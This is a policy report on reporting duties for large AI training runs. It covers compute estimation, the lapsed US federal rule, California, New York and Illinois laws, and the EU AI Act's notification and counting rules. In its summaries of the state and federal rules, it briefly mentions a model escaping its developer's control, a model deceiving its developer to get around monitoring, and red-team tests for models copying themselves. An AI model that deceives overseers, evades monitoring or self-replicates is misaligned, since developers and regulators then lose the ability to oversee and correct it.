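# Reporting duties for large AI training runs, and who must report first

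## What a training-compute report contains and what sequencing means

A training-compute report tells an authority how much computation an AI developer has used, or is about to use, to train a model. During training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest known runs took more than 10^26 FLOP. The United States in 2023 and the European Union in 2024 both included such counts in rules for developers, and proposals for agreements between states contain similar duties. Every such scheme has to specify what a report must contain. It also has to specify the sequencing, meaning which developers or states take on the duty first and which of them must act before others take their next step.

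Regulators like to use training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives this reason and three others. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so the burden falls on the richest firms. Finally, more compute has generally meant a more capable model, though this is now the weakest of the four reasons.

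### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Operations per second means the chip's peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the chips reach in training, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models. They put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

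A cluster of 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. It would take about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP, and under 10 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. The larger run would take 193 days at 20% utilisation and 64 days at 60%. The number format also matters because 8-bit arithmetic typically runs twice as fast as 16-bit on the same chip, so an estimate that assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two.

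A developer can also estimate compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, this rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Across 23 models, estimates from the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

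Deciding which computation to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues would count every computation that directly updates the released model's parameters. They would exclude compute spent on abandoned experiments and on generating most synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, although a recital of the EU's AI Act suggests that synthetic data should count. These exclusions leave out a large amount of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research-and-development compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese firms that disclosed their total spending in stock-market filings.

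### Compute as trigger and as content

Laws use compute in two ways. The first is as a trigger, where a developer takes on a duty if its training run passes a compute threshold. That duty may have nothing to do with compute, such as providing a safety plan or reporting accidents. The second is as content, where the developer must report the compute figure itself. A law can do either without the other, and the AI Act does both.

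The distinction between what triggers a report and what the report contains starts to matter once compute stops tracking capability. A compute trigger then misses models it should catch, and nobody reports them. The content of the reports that are filed is still somewhat useful, because accurate figures for chips and weeks show where a large run took place and who has the means to do another.

The European training-compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, still expects the threshold to become the cutoff in practice, because a regulator with few staff cannot test every model for systemic risk.

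### What a report covers, and when

A developer can report on several subjects, and the facts about each become available at different times.

| Subject | What the developer states | When it can state it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned run | Number and type of chips, expected utilisation, planned duration, estimated total | When it commits chips to the run, days or weeks before training |
| Computing cluster | Location, owner, peak operations per second | When it builds, buys or rents the cluster, often months before a given run |
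| Finished model | Actual compute, training time, basic design | At the end of training, typically two to six months after the start |
| Test results | Which dangerous abilities evaluators looked for and what they found | After training, and before release if the results are to affect it |
| Incidents | What went wrong and what the developer did about it | Within a set period after the event |

None of these substitutes for the others. A cluster report, for instance, gives the authority little more than an upper limit on the compute available for training. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete that many runs in a month. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

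The earlier a developer reports a planned run, the less accurate the report can be. Three to twelve months before the start, according to Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer knows roughly how many chips it will have but not much about the model. Small trial runs two to six weeks ahead improve the compute estimate. The exact figure is available only when training ends, which is too late to prevent anything. Erben and colleagues recommend notice when the developer commits its chips, which different passages of their study place anywhere from a few days to four weeks before the start. A fuller report would follow after training, and another once the model is final. This schedule depends on a start date, and a developer that keeps updating the same model doesn't have one.

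The report can go to a regulator, a technical body that tests models, the public or, under an agreement between states, another government or an international inspectorate. A developer willing to tell its own government how many chips it runs may well refuse to tell a rival government.

A reporting duty alone does not restrict training, so a developer that truthfully declares a run of 10^27 FLOP has complied and may go ahead. Verification means checking that the declaration is true and that no other reportable run went undeclared. A limit on training caps the size of runs or requires permission before they start. States can adopt reporting alone, but a limit without verification depends on each party's honesty, and verification is much easier with a declaration to check against. A party that doesn't want a cap therefore has some reason to be wary of even a modest reporting rule, since the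 rule would create part of the system for enforcing one.

### The possible orders of obligation

The main options are these:

- Universal: every party takes on the same duty from the same date.
- Leaders-first: those at the frontier report before anyone else has to.
- Followers-first: those behind report or accept inspection while those ahead stay exempt or join later.
- Tiered by size: duties grow with some measurable quantity, such as training compute, chips or revenue, whoever holds it.
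- Step-by-step reciprocity: each side discloses a little, and continues only when the other has matched it.

A compute threshold is worded as a universal rule, but if a legislator sets it near the frontier, only the leaders are above it on the day it takes effect. Whether the duty then spreads to other developers depends on whether the threshold moves. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute crosses a fixed threshold about a year after the leader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of them from 2023 to mid-2025. Projections by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 such models to 2,007, which is too wide a range to be of much use to a regulator for planning.

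Setting the threshold relative to the largest known run, for instance at a tenth of its compute, keeps the reporting duty on the leading developers permanently. Erben and colleagues list this option but warn that leading developers could then shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

### Why a lead makes the order contentious

If all developers stood level, the order would hardly matter. With a lead, each side has something different to lose.

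The leading developer has more secrets to expose. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor that learns what worked can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. By their figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research-and-development compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final runs, so knowing which experiments succeeded could be worth a great deal. Their evidence that followers save money this way is thin. MiniMax fits the pattern because it spent a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai does not.

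Parameter and token counts reveal much more about how a model was made than chip counts and running times do. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based estimate for regulation.

The follower instead fears being frozen in second place. If reporting leads to a cap, the leader will already have trained its best model and the follower will not. Disclosure would also show a rival exactly how far behind the follower is, and the gap can be large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The spread is smaller among the top American developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and that of SpaceXAI, the smallest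 of the five developers compared, at about 0.6 million.

### The weakening link between compute and capability

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, beat its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding and search. It probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before.

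The reason is how developers divide training between two stages. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as everything after it, known as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get far more out of post-training, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. These methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves what had taken $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough. It also expected the dip in compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods at scale.

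A careful count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, because it happens during training. The count leaves out inference-time computation, which happens after the developer has finished counting, even though a model can often do better by working longer on each answer.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a different problem. The new model gains capability that depended on someone else's compute. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models in this way. This raises the question of whether the distilled model's total should include the compute used to train the stronger model. Erben and colleagues would add only the compute that the stronger model uses to produce its outputs, and only where the method ties those outputs to the particular model being trained. Under that rule,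 a distilled model can fall well below a threshold that the stronger model crossed.

Caputo argues that rules based on pretraining scale may therefore become less effective just as more firms become able to build frontier models. He was writing in January 2025, amid reports that gains from pretraining had stalled. Those reports were disputed even then, but his point about the law holds as long as there are other ways to improve capability. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is becoming a weaker proxy, but still consider it the best one available before release. They would use it to pick out the 10 or 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and would not expect a fixed number of FLOP to correspond to the same level of capability from year to year.

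### What is public about the models of 2026

Little information about the compute used in large training runs is public. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no entry from 2026. For many of the older entries, the developers disclosed so little that Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest figure Epoch AI gives is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

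OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to a news article, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), the training run used 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. The article cites no source for the duration. Assuming H100 speed and 40% utilisation, the formula gives 3 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Faster chips would raise the total, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

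Anthropic has apparently disclosed more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company has stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov narrows the claim to most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Even on the narrow reading, a reporting duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP would not cover some models that Anthropic considers to have pushed the frontier. backslashN worries that if a frontier model needs so little compute, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous one.

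## United States: a federal reporting rule that lapsed and state laws for the largest developers

The United States has had one federal scheme for reporting large training runs. President Joe Biden ordered it in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made it a permanent regulation. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for frontier developers. These laws use the same main compute threshold as the federal scheme, but most of their duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The reports they require cover safety plans and accidents more than training itself.

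### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. The duty fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. They had to report on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
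- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do dangerous things, such as help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

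Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the reporting threshold for a model was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The cluster of 30,000 H100s that takes 96 days to perform 10^26 operations would pass 10^23 in under two and a half hours. The threshold for biological models is probably lower because they are small, and one could help someone design a pathogen without being good at anything else.

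The cluster threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit, and the order did not specify which to use. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster finishes a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 30,000-chip cluster would have been too small to report, but a company would still have had to report a run of 10^26 operations on it, which would take 96 days.

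The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines for a training run of this size. This was the only part of the scheme aimed at foreign developers, and it didn't depend on their cooperation because the provider would file the report.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Commerce first sent companies a one-off mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regular reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days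 to clarify an answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The proposal covered American citizens and companies, including foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, regardless of revenue. BIS raised the networking speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines sit in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between buildings joined by fast links. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third would count as two operations, removing one source of factor-of-two disagreements over operation counts. Biological models would have a separate survey.

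Here too, training compute mainly triggered the duty to report. The proposal listed planned training, ownership of weights, security and red-team results as topics for BIS's questions, but not a run's total FLOP. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have asked for it.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the 10^26 threshold was higher than all or virtually all models then in use had reached. A rule that formally covered everyone therefore applied in practice to only a few leading companies. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, but said the Commerce Secretary would update the thresholds, which might limit the growth.

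The companies' trade associations mostly objected to the workload. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and called this too low, because a report would need input from the teams running the computing infrastructure, building and testing models, forecasting customer demand and handling legal matters. It asked for annual reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wanted them once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. Both wanted BIS to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and CCIA thought email was too insecure for such sensitive material.

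Neither association asked BIS to drop the rule. With annual reporting, the government would still have learned who was training large models, but often too late to prepare for a particular one. If companies reported each January on their plans for the next six months, BIS might not hear about a run planned in August and finished in November until the following January.

CCIA's request for a consistent way to measure compute was stronger. BIS defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but did not say whether a developer should add up the compute used in separate stages of training one model. Two companies doing the same work could have reached different conclusions about whether they had to report.

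Other critics opposed the rule more fundamentally. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, called for BIS to withdraw it because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that the government had to know how reliable and secure these models were because military suppliers would come to rely on them, and that it had to prepare for adversaries using them. This is a plausible reason to ask about cybersecurity, but a less convincing one for a permanent system of reports on what every frontier model can do.

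The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the threshold itself. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) warned that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The warning about missed models has held up well, as GPT-5 shows, but the one about open-source projects is less convincing because almost no model had reached the threshold.

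### What the revocation ended

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule, so quarterly reporting never began. The revocation ended the instruction to collect these reports, the interim thresholds, and the instruction to make cloud providers report foreign customers. It did not affect the Defense Production Act, so the federal government still had, at that point, the legal power BIS had relied on.

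Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the next federal order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies decide which models qualify by running classified tests of cyber capabilities rather than by using a compute threshold. These tests measure capability directly, but agencies can run them only after a developer has trained the model.

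The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has been willing to intervene in a particular case without a general reporting rule. Members of Congress had proposed mandatory testing before release, but this was still only a proposal in July 2026. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. As of December 2026, no binding federal duty to report training runs appears to have replaced the one Trump revoked.

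### Three state laws

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take the same approach.

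| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the full duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large developers | Safety framework, risk assessments, regular summaries on internal use | Similar, with a more detailed framework | Similar, plus an annual independent audit |
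| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
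| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York start date and deadline come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models. The guide describes the RAISE Act as otherwise quite similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the act's penalties and the office that would receive reports when she signed it in December 2025. For Illinois, the deadlines come from Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the penalties from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, and the staggered start from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

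All three laws centre on the safety framework, a public document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. California can fine a developer for failing to follow the framework it wrote. A developer that commits to less therefore has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking, although its framework must address every topic the statute lists.

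Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. None of the other state laws comes as close to requiring regular reports on unreleased models. The office keeps the summaries confidential.

In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

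Illinois requires an audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the notable difference from California and New York. According to Carahsoft's summary, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and sends them to the state. The audit is a form of verification, but it applies only once a company counts as large, so an auditor has no reason under this law to examine a developer that claims to have trained nothing above 10^26 operations.

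A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have the full duties. Penalties could add up over many violations, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine, but the money alone would not deter a developer with a strong reason to hide something.

### Leaders first, by law

The revenue test puts these duties on the leading developers first, and California's legislature intended this. Its findings in SB 53 include the aim of alerting the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may be needed then. The law sets no date or condition for extending the duties to those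 developers.

A fixed threshold would eventually cover developers behind the frontier too, as their training runs and sales grew. SB 53 could prevent this. Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions so that they keep applying to developers at the frontier and to "well-resourced" ones. The department can only recommend changes, and it must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered.

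Compute determines which developers are covered, but the required reports contain almost no information about it. When a Californian frontier developer releases a model, it must publish its website, contact details, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Neither list includes the number of operations, the chips, the cluster's location or the training dates. The state could therefore receive every required document and still not know how large a run was or where it took place.

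A fuller report would not be hard to design. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose before training, including the expected dates, FLOP, training data and capability, as well as the cluster's location and the planned tests. He argues that the extra burden would be small because companies already have this information. A government could also compare the items with one another. For instance, it would have reason to ask questions if a company forecast a modest model but planned to use an enormous amount of compute. Changes in training methods make this comparison less reliable, but it would still catch crude misstatements.

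Belfield recognises that rivals could use the figures to work out release dates, performance and costs, and suggests giving the more sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as a company's home government. SB 53 already has a confidential channel for reports on internal use, so California could collect compute figures without publishing them.

The 10^26 trigger can also miss models from the largest companies. Anthropic has reportedly stated that most of its 2026 models stayed within that figure. If so, SB 53 requires no transparency reports for them, even though Anthropic's revenue is far above the law's threshold. The company may well publish reports anyway. The European Union's threshold, a tenth of the American figure, would cover many more of these models.

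### A small developer above the threshold

A startup can be small in revenue but large in funding and training compute. For example, it might have raised $1 billion from investors, have $20 million in annual revenue and train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. On 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the training run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

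Under the proposed federal rule, it would have had the same duties as OpenAI or Google. It would have had to notify BIS of the planned run up to six months ahead and answer questions about its security, the ownership of its weights and its red-team results.

In California, the startup has far fewer duties. It must publish the basic transparency report when it releases the model, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk), avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the law's whistleblower protections. It does not need a safety framework or have to send summaries of risks from internal use. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, covers only large frontier developers, so the $1 million fine does not apply to the startup even if it ignores these duties.

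Because New York's law is close to California's, the startup should expect similar basic duties there from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires all frontier developers to report critical incidents, but only large ones need the framework, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The startup would have 72 hours to report there as well, and would not need an annual audit.

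None of the three states would receive notice that the run was about to start. If the startup kept the finished model for its own use and had no reportable incident, it might never have to tell them that the model existed. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because frontier developers will offer their models in those states. That argument is reasonable for companies with products to sell, but much of the standard depends on the developer releasing its model.

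The startup becomes a large developer in the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million. It also becomes one if a company with that much revenue takes control of it, because the revenue test includes affiliates. Otherwise it can keep raising money and training larger models without moving into the upper tier.

### Regulating the company or the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for deciding which developers to regulate based on company-wide measures, such as annual spending on AI research and development, instead of the compute behind one model. The duties would then cover the company's conduct, including its security and its internal use of models.

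A threshold based on total spending has clear advantages over one based on compute. A company can't escape the rules by training more efficiently, and its models that use less compute stay covered. Total spending also includes the experiments that a count of the final run leaves out. A company knows before it begins a run whether it is covered, and outsiders can check its accounts more easily than its count of operations. Small developers and academics can ignore the rules.

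The state laws rely only partly on a company test, which decides who has the full duties but applies only to developers that have crossed a compute threshold for a model. The test also measures revenue instead of research spending. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford to comply, but it doesn't reliably show who can build a dangerous model. The hypothetical startup falls below the $500 million revenue threshold, but a spending test set at, say, $100 million a year would cover it.

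The main objection is that such a model may come from a company below any sensible company threshold, since a small developer can distil a stronger model or start from one whose weights are freely available. SB 53 would not cover that developer either, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Someone who adds a little training to another company's model doesn't qualify, even if the result is dangerous.

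Defenders of company-based rules can reply that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the developers that spend the most, so reports from those developers give the government time to prepare before others catch up. This seems right, but the warning is useful only if the government acts in that time, and more efficient training methods shorten it. The leading developers would also have to report what their models can do in enough detail for anyone to recognise the danger. A company-based test also doesn't determine when a report is due. To get notice of a large run, a government would still need a threshold for the run itself, even if that threshold applied only to large companies.

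All of these laws are harder to apply to foreign developers. SB 53 has no nationality test, and a large Chinese technology company would easily meet its revenue threshold. But California has little leverage over a company with no business there, and it cannot inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Biden's rule for cloud providers would have revealed foreign training runs only if they used rented American machines. A foreign developer using its own chips at home would not have had to report to Washington under any of these schemes.

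## European Union: one notification duty for every developer above a threshold

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has required developers to report large training runs since 2 August 2025. It has no revenue test, unlike the American state laws. Any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP for the EU market must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The startup with $20 million in revenue and a run of just over 10^26 FLOP would have the same duties under the Act as OpenAI.

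The rules are in five articles and apply to the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

- Article 51 sets the test for a model with "systemic risk".
- Article 52 covers notification, objections by the provider and designation by the Commission.
- Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
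- Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.
- Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these articles. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

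A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb, and a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute it took. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects the most advanced models to become more capable, but the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission changes it, so over time it covers more models that are far less capable than the most advanced ones.

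### When the notice is due

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will. The current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, does not specify when a provider can be expected to know. According to the guidelines, companies allocate compute before a large run, so they should estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then. Otherwise, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission once it expects to cross the threshold.

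Notice is therefore usually due before a run ends, though not always before it begins. The cluster of 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.45 × 10^25 operations in two weeks. If its owner made the estimate on the first day of training and took the full two weeks to notify, a run smaller than that could end before the notice arrived. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same cluster would have more than 80 days left.

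The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it. None of the American state laws requires this much information about compute. The guidelines don't specifically require the cluster's location, the number of chips or the training dates. Erben and colleagues had recommended including the chips, their expected utilisation and the length of the run, so that the Commission could check the total.

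### Which compute counts

The general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning go into one total, which settles the question that the proposed American rule left open. The guidelines also deal with several harder cases:

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
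| Training any existing models whose weights go into the new one | Training the stronger model used in distillation |
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Safety tests, and experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission even though no single stage reaches the threshold. Operations in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic count equally.

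The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. The provider must document its assumptions, and it can't rely on the early estimate once its records show that the model has crossed the threshold.

Distillation is a bigger gap because the compute that the stronger model uses to generate private training data counts toward the threshold but is usually small. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each contained 1,000 tokens of output and the model used a trillion parameters for each token, generating them would have taken about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, or about a quarter of one percent of the threshold.

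### Modified models

If a provider keeps developing its own model, the guidelines treat every version from the start of pretraining onwards as the same model. The compute for each update is added to the total, so a later update can take the model over the threshold. This avoids having to decide when an update becomes a new model.

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original posed systemic risk, so does the modified version, and the company must notify the Commission. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

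Llama 3.1 405B took 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of which is about 1.35 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without normally becoming a provider, but it would have to give notice if it used the same amount to train a new model. The Commission chose a relative rule because retraining a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third.

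That admission matters more with the newer post-training methods, which use a tenth as much compute as pretraining in Epoch AI's illustration. A company that did all the post-training on someone else's base model would fall far below the one-third figure, even if the result was much more dangerous than the original. That figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider.

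### Rebuttal and designation

When a provider above the threshold notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission will not accept that safety measures have removed the risk, because in its view the model still poses risks that the provider must keep managing.

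The Article 55 duties apply while the Commission decides. If it agrees with the provider, the duties stop, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Unlike the leading developers, a developer that reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold years after them has a good case for avoiding these duties, though it must still notify the Commission.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation is the Act's main way to cover capable models that stay below the threshold through efficient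 training or distillation, but the Commission must first find out about them without a notification from the provider.

If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Offering the model through an app, a cloud service or a download is enough. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Chinese developer is the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the Brazilian company becomes the provider and takes on the duties, even though it did not train the model.

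The EU duty reaches further in practice than California's can, because many foreign developers want European customers. It does not cover developers that stay out of the EU market, but the guidelines count some internal use as being on the market, such as use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that an American or Chinese company trains purely for its own research would normally not be covered, even at 10^27 FLOP.

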